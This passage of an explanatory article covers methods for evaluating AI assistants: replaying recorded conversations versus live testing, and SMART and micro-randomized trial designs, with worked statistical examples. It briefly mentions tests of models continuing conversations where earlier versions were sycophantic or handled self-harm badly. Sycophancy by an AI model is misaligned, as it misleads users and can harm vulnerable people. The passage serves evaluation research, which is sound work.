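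Chen and colleagues therefore looked at individual verdicts. They selected pairs of models in which one passed a scenario live and the other failed it. One model, the source, supplied its recorded conversation, and the other, the target, took the test again with that material. This is how often the target's verdict changed to match the source's:

| Live verdicts | With the source's user messages | With the source's whole history |
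|---|---|---|
| Source passed, target failed | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| Source failed, target passed | 54.2% | 60.4% |

When models were tested on their own recordings, verdicts changed in 3.6% of cases if only the user's messages were replayed and in none if the whole history was replayed. The four percentages in the table match 22, 30, 26 and 29 cases out of 48, which suggests that the samples were small.

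As with Turn Surgery, the percentages probably overstate the effect, because the researchers selected cases by their original results. Suppose two models each pass a given scenario half the time by chance. When one passes and the other fails, the failing model would pass a second live test half the time without borrowing anything. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being unusually bad or good to be less extreme the next time.

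The control does not rule this out, because it reuses an old conversation instead of starting a new one. It suggests that chance variation in the models' replies rarely changes a verdict when the user's messages stay the same. But in a new live conversation, the simulated user might phrase a requirement differently or reveal it at another point. A better baseline would be the share of selected targets whose verdict changes in a second live run. If that share were 20%, borrowed user messages would account for changes in roughly 26% and 34% of cases, rather than 46% and 54%.

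Another of their experiments is probably less affected by luck, because it began with 320 cases that models had failed consistently. When the researchers put all the user's information into one message, the models passed 160 of them. In scenarios like the bakery's, a model may notice the limits early and then give in as the user adds requests. A history taken from another model's conversation can leave out concessions the tested model would have made, or include ones that only the other model made.

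### How borrowed histories change scores and rankings

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the conversation history in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, which introduces PALATE, a benchmark for chatbots that play fictional characters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and wrote two versions of the character's replies, one specific and natural and the other generic and repetitive, while keeping the user's messages and all plot events. Four models each wrote the next reply at 20 points in every conversation, which gave 100 replies per model for each version. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

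| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

Zhu and colleagues report that, relative to the original history, the better history raised the average score by 0.21 and the worse one lowered it by 0.13. These two shifts are less reliable than the overall difference of 0.33 between the rewritten versions. The baseline score of 4.43 comes from one shared set of 100 replies, rather than from each of the four models continuing the original history, so the shifts may partly reflect differences between the models and whatever wrote those replies.

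The judge might also have rewarded replies for the good writing that came before them. To check, the researchers kept the replies fixed and swapped the histories the judge saw. On average, replies written after the better history still scored 0.49 higher, while showing the judge the better history lowered scores by 0.16. The models therefore did write better replies after better histories.

The ranking barely changed between the two versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they were only 0.01 apart after the worse history. The gaps between assistants changed more. GPT-5.1 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.37 after the better history and by 0.84 after the worse one.

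The experiment had no live condition, but PALATE's main evaluation scored the same four models on the same general criteria in free conversations with simulated users. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come last after both rewritten histories, scored 4.50 there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.34. The comparison is loose because the characters and users differed, but it suggests that replaying two different histories can produce the same ranking even when live conversations would produce another.

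Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence that does not depend on selecting disagreements, in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They used 200 conversations per benchmark and had each of nine models write the last reply, both after its own earlier replies and after those of each of the other eight models. The user's messages stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of continuing from another model's replies. In one benchmark, Multi-IF, each of three user messages adds requirements that a program can check. Continuing from another model's replies changed the success rate on Multi-IF by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The change was statistically significant at the 95% level for 18 of the 72 combinations of different models, compared with about four expected by chance.

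When each model continued from its own replies, GPT-5-nano ranked last of the nine, with a success rate of 33.3%. When every model continued from Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies, GPT-5-nano reached 46.5% and tied for third. Among the other eight, only two pairs of neighbors swapped places.

Khraishi and colleagues also fitted a model that helps explain when rankings change. For a history written by A and a last reply written by B, the change in B's score is

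Δ = c + α_A + β_B + error

Here c is a constant, α_A measures how helpful A's histories are in general, and β_B measures how B responds to other models' histories in general. If every candidate continues histories from the same outside model, c + α_A adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the ranking, but differences in β_B can change it. On Multi-IF, β was +0.078 for GPT-5-nano and −0.042 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 12-point difference is large compared with the 17-point gap between the best and worst models on their own histories. The β values on the two benchmarks were only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so an evaluator can't measure them once and use them to correct every later test.

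### Choosing a memory system from another assistant's conversations

Replayed conversations may be especially misleading for assistants that keep notes on their users, because what an assistant can store depends on what its users tell it. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AMEMGYM* with simulated users whose circumstances changed over many sessions. After each period, the assistant answered questions that required up-to-date knowledge of the user. A memory score of 0 means the assistant did no better than guessing, and 1 means it did as well as when given all the facts.

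In the live test, each assistant held its own conversations. In the replay test, it built its memory from conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. These are the results for five versions of one memory system, which used the same language model and updated their notes equally often:

| Recent messages kept in view | Notes retrieved | Live score | Replay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.261 | 0.262 |
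| 4 | 30 | 0.291 | 0.253 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.251 | 0.248 |

When 30 notes were retrieved, keeping four recent messages in view was the best setting live and the worst in replay. Among all ten memory setups tested, the live winner ranked fourth in replay. A developer who relied on replay would have chosen the version that retrieves ten notes, which scored 0.016 lower than the winner live. The loss is small, and with only 20 simulated users, some of the reordering may be noise.

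Replay matched the live ranking more closely for plain language models than for memory setups. The rank correlation between the live and replay tests, which is 1 when the orders are identical, works out at about 0.92 for the eight language models and 0.79 for the ten memory setups. The main exception among the language models was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose score fell from 0.269 live to 0.204 in replay, moving it from third place to fifth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that replay can substitute for live conversations when comparing language models, with exceptions, but they used live results for the rest of their study.

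Replay can therefore separate strong models from weak ones in many cases. It is less reliable for close comparisons and for choices whose effects depend on how the assistant conducts its own conversations.

### When replay is enough

Replay takes fewer model calls than live testing. A TurnFlow scenario takes about 9 calls to the tested model and 17 to the simulator's language model, while a last-reply test takes one call to the tested model. The saving matters most when the alternative is to recruit people. Live tests with simulated users can also be affordable. Chen and colleagues spent about $300 simulating conversations for their original comparison of 12 models, not counting the judging or the computing costs of two models they ran themselves.

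Replay is also repeatable, and it allows paired comparisons. If two assistants answer the same n histories, their scores have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference in average scores is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

With a correlation of 0.6, a paired test needs 40% as many cases as a test with separate histories for each assistant. Live tests can also give both assistants the same scenarios, but the conversations then diverge, which usually weakens the correlation. Pairing reduces only random error, though. In the vaccine example, a last-reply test with the correcting assistant's histories would rank the wrong policy higher no matter how many histories it used.

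The last-reply test measures the right quantity for some questions, such as whether a model can recover from a bad start. To test this, Anthropic gives its Claude models real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older versions sometimes handled badly, and has them continue from the middle. The model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. The test doesn't measure how likely the model is to respond well from the beginning. Anthropic later used the same method with conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user.

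Products that switch models during a conversation raise another such question, because the new model actually inherits another model's replies. Khraishi and colleagues recommend testing possible replacements on old conversation histories before an upgrade.

Replay can also work well when the new assistant resembles the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes having a new model write the next reply in recent real conversations, then using the results to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions held up against data collected after release. The histories come from real use, so they cover ordinary situations and give the model few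 signs that it is being tested. They also need to be recent. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures, or failure rates, as current use.

Similarity between the old and new assistants limits how wrong a last-reply test can be. If, at any given history, they would choose different kinds of reply at most 2% of the time, and wording within a kind makes no difference, they have nine chances to diverge before the last reply of a ten-turn conversation. Their histories therefore differ in at most 9 × 2% = 18% of conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the test can then be wrong by at most 0.18, and is usually wrong by much less. There is no such guarantee for a new assistant that asks questions where the old one gave answers.

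Reweighting the recorded conversations can sometimes correct for such differences, but only if the old assistant sometimes behaved as the new one would. Otherwise, an evaluator can replay histories from two quite different assistants and run a small live test on the same scenarios. If the two replays and the live test rank the leading candidates differently, the evaluator should choose between them using a larger live test, with users realistic enough for their reactions to count as evidence.

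## How does a SMART work, and what would one on an assistant look like?

In a live test, every user reacts to what the tested assistant wrote, so borrowed histories are no longer a problem. The simplest live test randomly assigns each user to one of two assistants. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) also randomizes choices later in the conversation, which lets researchers compare several complete policies at once. Medical and behavioral researchers have run dozens of these trials. No SMART of a general-purpose AI assistant appears to have been published, so the assistant trials in this section are worked examples and proposals.

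### Randomizing more than once

Most SMARTs follow the same steps:

1. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two or more starting treatments.
2. Some time later, they sort participants into responders and non-responders, using a measure they fixed in advance.
3. Responders continue as before, and the researchers randomly assign each non-responder to one of two or more follow-up treatments.
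4. The researchers measure the final outcome for everyone.

Each combination of a starting treatment and a follow-up for non-responders is a complete policy. With two options at each stage, the trial has four of these embedded policies.

*A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* (Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues, 2025) found 80 SMARTs, 35 of which had finished. Sixty-two randomize only non-responders a second time, ten randomize everyone again, and eight randomize only responders. Researchers often re-randomize only non-responders because they see no reason to change a treatment that is working (Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2017, *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)*). In an example from that paper, overweight adults start with a mobile app, either alone or with coaching. The researchers check participants'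 weight after two, four and eight weeks, and anyone who has lost less than half a pound a week on average is randomized again straight away.

A lecture by Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, describes a more elaborate trial of ways to keep people with HIV in care. Patients started with standard care, text messages or travel vouchers. Those who came at least 14 days late for a clinic visit then received one of three kinds of help. Those who kept their appointments either continued or stopped their text messages or vouchers. This design has 15 embedded policies, which depend only on the starting treatment and whether the patient missed a visit. A policy that also depended on the patient's age would not be embedded, although researchers could still use the trial's data to study it.

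*A Brief Introduction to Multi-Stage Trials for Developing Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (Seewald, 2021) stresses that the response measure is part of every embedded policy. If a clinic adopts the winning policy but defines non-response differently, it has adopted an untested policy. Researchers can also randomize the definition. In ExTENd, a trial on alcohol use disorder, the first randomization assigned patients to a strict or a lenient definition of non-response to the drug naltrexone.

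The design goes back to work Philip Lavori and Ree Dawson published in 2000, which Susan Murphy developed further in 2005. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* credits Murphy with pioneering the design and lists two well-known trials as examples, CATIE on schizophrenia drugs and STAR*D on depression treatments.

### A trial with 61 minimally verbal children

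*Communication Interventions for Minimally Verbal Children With Autism* (Kasari, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) used a SMART to find out whether therapists should start with a speech-generating device, which is a tablet or similar machine that speaks when the child selects a symbol. The 61 children were aged five to eight. Most used fewer than 20 different words in a 20-minute play session, despite at least two years of earlier treatment.

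All the children had two hours a week of play-based therapy that taught shared attention and spoken language. The researchers randomly assigned 31 children to therapy with the device and 30 to therapy with speech alone. Therapists in the first group had to use the device for at least half of the language they modeled.

After 12 weeks, the researchers compared 14 language measures with their starting values. Seven came from a play session with an assessor who didn't know which treatment the child was receiving, and seven came from the therapy itself. A child who had improved by at least 25% on seven or more of the 14 measures counted as an early responder. Early responders continued with the same treatment for another 12 weeks. Slow responders in the device group had their treatment increased to three hours a week. Only slow responders in the speech group were randomized again, either to three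 hours a week or to the device. The trial therefore had three embedded policies.

The main outcome was the number of spontaneous, communicative utterances in a 20-minute play session, whether the child spoke them or used the device. At week 24, children who had started with the device averaged 61.9 and the others 40.3, a difference of 21.6 (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 32.4). In the device group, 92% of utterances were spoken rather than produced with the device. Twelve weeks after treatment ended, at week 36, the difference had shrunk to 7.3, and its confidence interval included zero.

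Kasari and colleagues then compared the three policies with a weighted analysis. The policy that started with the device scored 58.5, and the two that started with speech scored 42.7 and 39.6. Every child who started with the device followed the same policy, so the 58.5 and the earlier 61.9 are estimates of the same quantity from different statistical models. The article is inconsistent about which speech-first policy did better. In the text, 42.7 is the score for adding the device, but in the note under the table it is the score for adding hours.

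This matters little, because the trial provided almost no information about that choice. About 62% of the speech group responded early, which left roughly 11 children for the second randomization, or five or six for each option. The researchers had planned to recruit 97 children but couldn't find enough who qualified. Even a trial that meets its recruitment target has fewer participants at each later randomization. In a worked example in *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing experimental designs for digital interventions, 400 people enter a SMART and half of them respond, so only the other 200 are randomized again.

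A larger SMART can also end without a clear winner. In *Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Kasari, Shire and colleagues (2025) compared eight embedded policies in 194 children, all of whom were randomized twice. They found no significant difference between the two starting treatments and only modest differences among the policies. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about the device, since neither starting treatment in this trial was the device.

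### A SMART with 2,000 users

Suppose 2,000 users who have told an assistant something false about flu vaccines enter a SMART. The system flips a coin to decide whether the assistant corrects the user or asks for reasons. If the user pushes back, the system flips another coin to decide whether the assistant presents evidence or asks why. If the results match the probabilities in the running example exactly, the counts are as follows:

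| Opening | Reaction | Second reply | Users | Accurate belief a week later | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Engages | Not randomized | 500 | 350 | 2 |
| Correct | Pushes back | Evidence | 250 | 50 | 4 |
| Correct | Pushes back | "Why?" | 250 | 75 | 4 |
| Ask | Engages | Not randomized | 400 | 280 | 2 |
| Ask | Pushes back | Evidence | 300 | 150 | 4 |
| Ask | Pushes back | "Why?" | 300 | 90 | 4 |

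Of the users in the trial, 700 had experiences consistent with "ask, then evidence". Of these, 400 engaged after a question, and 300 pushed back and then saw evidence. In total, 430 of the 700 ended up with an accurate belief, a simple average of 0.614. The policy's true value is 0.58. The simple average is too high because it includes every user who engaged after a question but only half of those who pushed back, and users who pushed back do worse.

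Weighting restores the right proportions, as it did in the example of users' moods. In *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes*, which reports a SMART with the same structure, responders have a weight of 2 because they had a one-half chance of receiving the treatments they got. Non-responders have a weight of 4 because their chance was one quarter. In general, the weight is 1/p₁ for a user who enters only the first randomization and 1/(p₁p₂) for a user who enters both, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the options the user received. Let C_i(π) be 1 if user i's experience is consistent with policy π, and 0 otherwise. The estimated value is

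V̂(π) = Σ W_i C_i(π) Y_i / Σ W_i C_i(π)

For "ask, then evidence" this gives

(2 × 280 + 4 × 150) / (2 × 400 + 4 × 300) = 1,160 / 2,000 = 0.58

Unweighted averages would overestimate the value of all four policies and put the two worst in the wrong order. They would give "correct, then evidence" 0.533 and "ask, then ask why" 0.529, although the true values are 0.45 and 0.46.

The squared standard error of the weighted estimate is approximately

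Σ W_i² C_i(π) (Y_i − V̂(π))² / (Σ W_i C_i(π))²

which gives a standard error of 0.020 here. "Ask, then evidence" leads "correct, then ask why" by 0.08, and the standard error of this lead is 0.028. If the same 2,000 users had instead entered an ordinary trial with 500 in each of four arms, it would have been 0.031. The ordinary trial would need about 28% more users to be as precise.

The SMART does better than the ordinary trial because its policies share users. Everyone who engages after an opening question counts toward the estimates for both policies that open with a question. The estimate for "ask, then evidence" therefore uses 700 users, compared with 500 in the ordinary trial. Because the 700 users are weighted unequally, they provide about as much information as 625 equally weighted users (their effective sample size).

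The gain is larger when two policies have the same opening. "Ask, then evidence" beats "ask, then ask why" by 0.12, with a standard error of 0.024 in the SMART and 0.031 in the four-arm trial. The four-arm trial would need about 3,300 users to match the SMART's standard error. In the SMART, the same 400 engaged users count toward both averages, so if they happen to do unusually well, both averages rise and the difference hardly changes. *SMARTAR*, which presents software for designing and analyzing SMARTs, warns that standard methods for separate groups don't account for this overlap. In this comparison, they would give a standard error of 0.028 instead of 0.024.

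A simulation of diabetes treatment supports the same conclusion. *Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART) to identify optimal sequences* compares a SMART with a multi-arm trial of the same policies. At the same sample size, the SMART was more likely to identify the best policy.

The simplest comparison in a SMART is between the starting treatments. Egesa and colleagues found that the primary aim was to compare single treatments, usually the starting ones, in 65 of the 80 trials, and to compare embedded policies in only 14. In the example, comparing the openings gives asking a lead of 0.045, the same as in the earlier table of Q-values. That lead applies only to an assistant that flips a coin after pushback, which no developer would deploy. A developer who wants the best policy should base the sample size on the comparison between policies.

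The table also contains comparisons that the coin flips don't justify. For example, evidence works for 50% of those who push back after a question and 20% of those who push back after a correction, but these may be different kinds of people. Montoya and colleagues make a similar point about the HIV trial. The trial can estimate the outcome if everyone followed a given policy, but not if everyone missed a visit and then got extra help, because no one randomized the missed visits.

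### Randomizing whole assistants instead

Developers can compare assistants without a SMART by building several, giving each user one at random and comparing the averages. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, did this with 915 US adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. They randomly assigned each person to no message, patient information written by experts, a single message from GPT-4.1, or a conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to use motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words.

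Participants rated how strongly they intended to take a stool test in the next year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no message, the chatbot raised this rating by 13.8 points, the single message by 12.9 and the expert text by 7.5. The trial didn't detect a difference between the chatbot and the single message, even though people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. It also didn't show that the two work equally well, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.1 to 4.8 points, slightly beyond the 4.3-point margin that Sehgal and colleagues used to define equivalence. The trial measured only intentions, so the effects on actual screening are unknown.

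This comparison was between whole interventions, so a SMART would have added nothing to it. But a developer can't tell from the result how to improve the chatbot. The chatbot may have opened conversations well and then handled reluctant people badly, or the other way round.

Comparing versions of one assistant can help if they differ in only one respect. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a trial of three chatbots that teach a psychological self-help technique in Farsi. One version uses several cooperating language-model agents, and another puts the same prompts into a single sequence. But the two versions also choose exercises differently, so either change could explain a difference in outcomes.

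Randomizing whole assistants can be the same as running a SMART. Norwood and colleagues point out that, with fixed probabilities, researchers can either randomize people at each stage or assign them to complete embedded policies at the start, and it makes no difference which. In the vaccine example, the computer could flip both coins when the user arrives and use the second result only if the user pushes back. Of the 500 users assigned to "ask, then evidence", 200 would engage and 300 would push back. Their average is (140 + 150) / 500 = 0.58, with no weighting needed.

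That average has the larger standard error of the four-arm trial. To get the precision of the SMART, an analyst has to combine the 200 engaged users in this arm with the 200 who engaged after a question in the "ask, then ask why" arm. This is valid only if the two assistants behave identically except after a user pushes back. The gain in precision therefore comes from building the policies out of shared parts and recording which parts each user received, so it isn't available when comparing finished assistants from four different companies.

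Seewald recommends a SMART only when researchers want to develop an adaptive policy and are unsure what to do at more than one decision point. If a developer has already decided that the assistant will open with a question and is unsure only how it should reply to pushback, an ordinary trial can give every user the question and randomize those who push back. If the developer is unsure only about the opening, a two-arm trial is enough.

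### Testing one change at a time

Companies commonly use A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by giving each to randomly chosen users. A developer could run one A/B test on the opening and another on the reply to pushback, but separate tests can miss the best combination.

Suppose the current assistant opens by correcting the user and asks why if the user pushes back, and that this policy has a value of 0.50. Changing only the opening lowers the value to 0.46, and changing only the second reply lowers it to 0.45. A developer who A/B tests each change separately therefore keeps the current assistant and never learns that making both changes would raise the value to 0.58. A SMART would reveal this, as would a four-arm trial of whole policies.

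*Simulating A/B testing versus SMART designs for LLM-driven patient engagement* (Basu, Schillinger and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for messages that remind patients about preventive care, such as mammograms. In the simulated SMART, patients first get an empathetic or a factual text message from a language model. The trial then randomizes the timing of a second message to those who don't respond. Patients who still don't respond hear from either a language model or a human. The alternative is three separate A/B tests, each with a third as many patients as the SMART.

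Basu and colleagues measured how often each approach detected that a treatment worked better for one group of patients than another, not how well it estimated the value of a policy. At the largest sample size and effect, the SMART detected a difference between patients with and without chronic disease at the last stage in 97.2% of simulations, against 28.6% for the A/B test. The A/B test was better at detecting a difference between age groups at the first stage (25.1% against 6.7%). They write that the SMART also did better at the middle stage, but their figures show the opposite (14.7% for the SMART and 25.7% for the A/B test).

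The poor first-stage result probably comes from the statistical model that Basu and colleagues used, which combined all three stages. It can't come from the SMART design itself, because the first stage is the same randomized comparison as the first A/B test, with three times as many patients, so the same analysis should detect the difference more often. With both approaches, about 9% to 28% of tests also found differences that didn't exist, well above the intended 5%, partly because the researchers didn't correct for testing several differences at once. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about which design is better, and it covers single messages, not conversations.

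### Specifying the trial for an assistant

The closest published trial to a SMART on an assistant may be a pilot of LvL UP, a digital lifestyle coach, in Singapore. According to *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial*, users counted as non-responders if they had completed fewer than six coaching sessions after four weeks or rated the sessions below four out of five for usefulness. Those users were then randomized again. A trial within a single conversation has to identify non-responders and randomize them again within seconds.

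The first task is to define the kinds of reply. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) recommends that chatbots for surveys choose from a small set of understandable actions, such as types of follow-up question, so that researchers can analyze and audit what they do. For the vaccine trial, the definitions might be:

- **Correct:** say that the belief is false and give the accurate fact, without asking a question.
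- **Ask for reasons:** ask one open question about why the user holds the belief, without saying whether it is true.
- **Evidence:** describe at least one relevant research finding and explain what it shows.
- **"Why?":** ask what the user objects to, without giving new evidence.

Fresh and Shin note that a developer can program an AI to respond in a predetermined way at a particular moment in the conversation. In a SMART, a separate program should make the random choice and add the matching instruction to the assistant's context. If the language model makes the choice itself, it may not follow the intended probabilities, and the user's message may influence it. The program should log each choice and its probability. The researchers also have to decide when to remove the instruction, since it could affect later replies if it stays in the context. For the rest of the conversation, all users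 should get the same model with the same standing instructions.

Next, the system has to classify the user's reaction before the assistant can answer. The therapists in the 2025 autism trial rated each child's progress on a seven-point scale, and the agents in *Structure Matters* decide during the conversation when to move to the next stage. In the vaccine trial, a second language model could label each user message as "pushes back" or "does not push back", with its version and prompt fixed throughout. As in the weight-loss trial, the researchers could randomize each user again when pushback first occurs, perhaps within the first five user messages. They also need a rule for users who leave without answering. These users get a first reply but no second, so they remain in the analysis with a weight of 2.

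The second randomization is fair even when the classifier is wrong, because the classifier's label determines which users enter it. The trial then estimates the value of a policy that presents evidence when this particular classifier labels a user as pushing back, so a developer who deploys the winning policy with a different classifier may get different results. Classifier errors also make the policies more alike. If the classifier misses a fifth of the users who push back after a question, and these users get the same standard reply under both policies, the difference between evidence and "why?" falls from 0.12 to 0.096.

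Finally, the researchers have to check whether the assistant gave the kind of reply the program assigned. Kasari and colleagues checked a fifth of the therapy sessions in the first autism trial and found that therapists followed the procedures about 94% of the time. Instructing an assistant to give a certain kind of reply doesn't guarantee that it will. Sehgal and colleagues found that 65% of the turns in their chatbot's conversations contained teaching, while only about 1% invited people to consider another perspective. They concluded that the chatbot mostly supplied facts and discussed practical barriers, which may be one reason it didn't do better than the single message. For the vaccine trial, raters who don't know which kind of reply was assigned could label a random sample, and a language model checked against their labels could label the rest.

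Researchers should not drop the replies that fail this check. Suppose that half of the 300 users assigned to evidence are mildly annoyed and half are angry, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 whatever the assistant says. The assistant follows the instruction with 90% of the mildly annoyed users and 50% of the angry ones. Among users who received the assigned reply, the success rate is (135 × 0.8 + 75 × 0.2) / 210 = 0.59, but the rate for the whole group is 0.50. Keeping all 300 users in the group that the coin put them in avoids this error and measures the value of giving the instruction, including when the assistant doesn't follow it.

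The system could also reject a reply that fails the check and write a new one before the user sees anything. This makes the versions more distinct, but the check becomes part of the policy, so the developer would have to keep it after the trial.

### Changing the probabilities during the trial

Most SMARTs keep their randomization probabilities fixed. Norwood and colleagues instead propose shifting them toward the policies that have done best so far, so that fewer people get a poor treatment. They use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that bases an option's probability on how likely it is to be the best. To estimate this for each policy, a computer repeatedly draws plausible values for all the policies, given the results so far, and counts how often each one comes out on top. If ρ_j is this share for policy j, its new randomization probability is

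r_j = ρ_j^c / Σ_k ρ_k^c

The damping constant c lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the four policies have shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. With c = 1, the new probabilities equal these shares. With c = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.48, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13, and with c = 0, each is 0.25.

Early results can be misleading, and a trial that reacts to them too strongly may keep favoring an inferior policy. Norwood and colleagues therefore start with a period of fixed randomization. They also allow for a minimum probability for every option, which preserves overlap. Adaptive probabilities complicate the final analysis because the usual estimates may no longer follow a normal distribution, so they developed reweighted versions of those estimates. In simulations based on real SMARTs, participants had better outcomes and the trials were better at identifying the best policy. Comparisons of the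 embedded policies after the trial were only slightly worse or no worse.

The method has to allow the effect of the second treatment to depend on the first. RA-SMART, an earlier method, doesn't allow this, so it would be a poor choice for the vaccine example, where the best reply to pushback depends on the opening.

The vaccine trial measures its outcome a week after the conversation, so if all 2,000 users join within a few days, the system has no outcomes to learn from until randomization is over. Using engagement as a faster substitute would lead the system to assign more users to corrections, the worse opening.

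Adaptive randomization is more useful when users arrive steadily over several months and there are many policies to compare. When the probabilities change during the trial, randomizing at each stage is no longer equivalent to assigning whole policies at the start, because new results may arrive between a person's first and second treatments. Hardly any new results will arrive during a ten-minute conversation, so an evaluator can choose the whole policy when the user arrives. Norwood and colleagues recommend this approach when simplicity matters or little new information would accumulate between stages.

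## How can a conversation of twenty turns be randomized?

The vaccine SMART had two decision points and four policies to compare. If an assistant can choose between two kinds of reply at each of 20 turns, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of replies. An experiment that randomized every turn for 10,000 users would cover less than 1% of these sequences, mostly with one user each. If users can also react to each reply in two ways, the number of possible adaptive policies has more than 315,000 digits.

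No trial can estimate a separate value for each of these. Researchers can instead estimate how much one kind of reply helps at a given turn, averaged over everything else that happens in the conversation. They can do this with a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant at many decision points.

### Randomizing each eligible turn

The design comes from mobile health, where apps send people prompts throughout the day. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, describe trials that randomize each participant hundreds or thousands of times. With an assistant, the procedure at each turn would be as follows:

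1. The system checks whether the turn is eligible, meaning that either kind of reply would be acceptable. A turn might be ineligible if the user has mentioned an emergency.
2. At an eligible turn, a program draws one kind of reply with a known probability, such as 0.5. At other turns, the assistant replies as usual.
3. The system logs the draw, its probability and a proximal outcome, such as whether the user's next message engages with the reply.

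Analysts then pool the eligible turns of all users. Eligibility must depend only on what happened before the draw. If analysts kept only the turns that users answered, the assistant's reply would affect which turns they counted.

Pooling turns gives a more precise estimate from the same number of users. Suppose 1,000 users have six eligible turns each, and the proximal outcome occurs about half the time. With 6,000 draws, the estimated difference between two kinds of reply has a standard error of about 0.013, provided the difference is similar across users and turns. Randomizing each user only once would give a standard error of 0.032.

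### The causal excursion effect

Let A_t be 1 if the program draws one kind of reply at turn t, such as evidence, and 0 if it draws the other, such as "why?". Let I_t be 1 if the turn is eligible, and Y_{t+1} the proximal outcome. S_t stands for any features of the history that the analyst wants to examine, such as the turn number. With Ā_{t−1} for all the earlier draws, the causal excursion effect is

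β(t, s) = E[Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 1) − Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 0) | I_t = 1, S_t = s]

The assistant follows the trial's random policy up to turn t and then makes an "excursion" from it by giving a particular reply. The effect is an average over everything S_t leaves out, including the earlier replies.

Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the idea to an outcome measured at the end. Let D be the trial's policy. D_t¹ is the same policy, except that it always gives reply 1 at turn t if the turn is eligible, and D_t⁰ always gives reply 0 there. The distal effect is

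τ(t) = E[Y(D_t¹) − Y(D_t⁰)]

All turns before and after t keep the trial's randomization probabilities, so the method remains workable with many turns. Older models of whole treatment sequences need more parameters than such a trial can reliably estimate, unless researchers add strong assumptions.

The two effects can have opposite signs. In the vaccine example, opening with a question lowers engagement by 0.10, but it raises the share of users with an accurate belief a week later by 0.045 if the program flips a fair coin after pushback.

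The proximal effect covers only eligible turns, whereas the distal effect covers all users and includes any influence of a reply on later eligibility. Suppose a reply directly raises the chance of success by 0.05 but makes 20% of users leave before the next eligible turn. Half of those users would have received another reply at that turn, raising their chance of success by 0.10. The distal effect is then 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.04. This difference matters for assistants because users can end a conversation whenever they like.

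### Estimating the effect

If the randomization probability p is constant, an ordinary regression over the eligible turns is enough. Qian, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, fit

Y_{t+1} ≈ Z_t α + (A_t − p) S_t β

Z_t contains control variables from the history, such as the length of the user's last message. β gives the effect, which is a single average when S_t = 1. Adding the turn number to S_t shows whether the effect changes during the conversation.

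Subtracting p from A_t is called centering. Because the program makes the draw, A_t − p averages zero at every history. A poor choice of control variables therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it in large samples. This is useful in conversations because nobody can write down a correct model of how users will respond to every possible history. The standard errors still have to account for similarity between turns from the same user.

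If the probabilities depend on the history, each turn also needs a weight:

W_t = p̃(A_t | S_t) / p_t(A_t | H_t)

Here p_t is the probability the program used. The analyst replaces p in the centering with a chosen p̃, which may depend only on S_t. Suppose the program presents evidence with probability 0.8 to mildly annoyed users and 0.2 to angry ones, and the analyst wants one average effect. With p̃ = 0.5, the common combinations of mood and reply get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the rare ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

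For a distal outcome and a constant p, Qian's estimator at a single turn is equivalent to

τ̂(t) = (1/n) Σ_i I_it [A_it/p − (1 − A_it)/(1 − p)] (Y_i − m_it)

where m_it is a prediction of user i's final outcome from the history before the draw. As with the control variables, a bad prediction adds noise without causing bias.

Detecting distal effects usually takes many more users because a single reply out of twenty may change the final result very little. With six eligible turns per user, a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, and 80% power, it takes about 520 users to detect an average effect of 0.05 per reply and about 13,000 to detect an effect of 0.01.

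### The effect depends on the other replies in the trial

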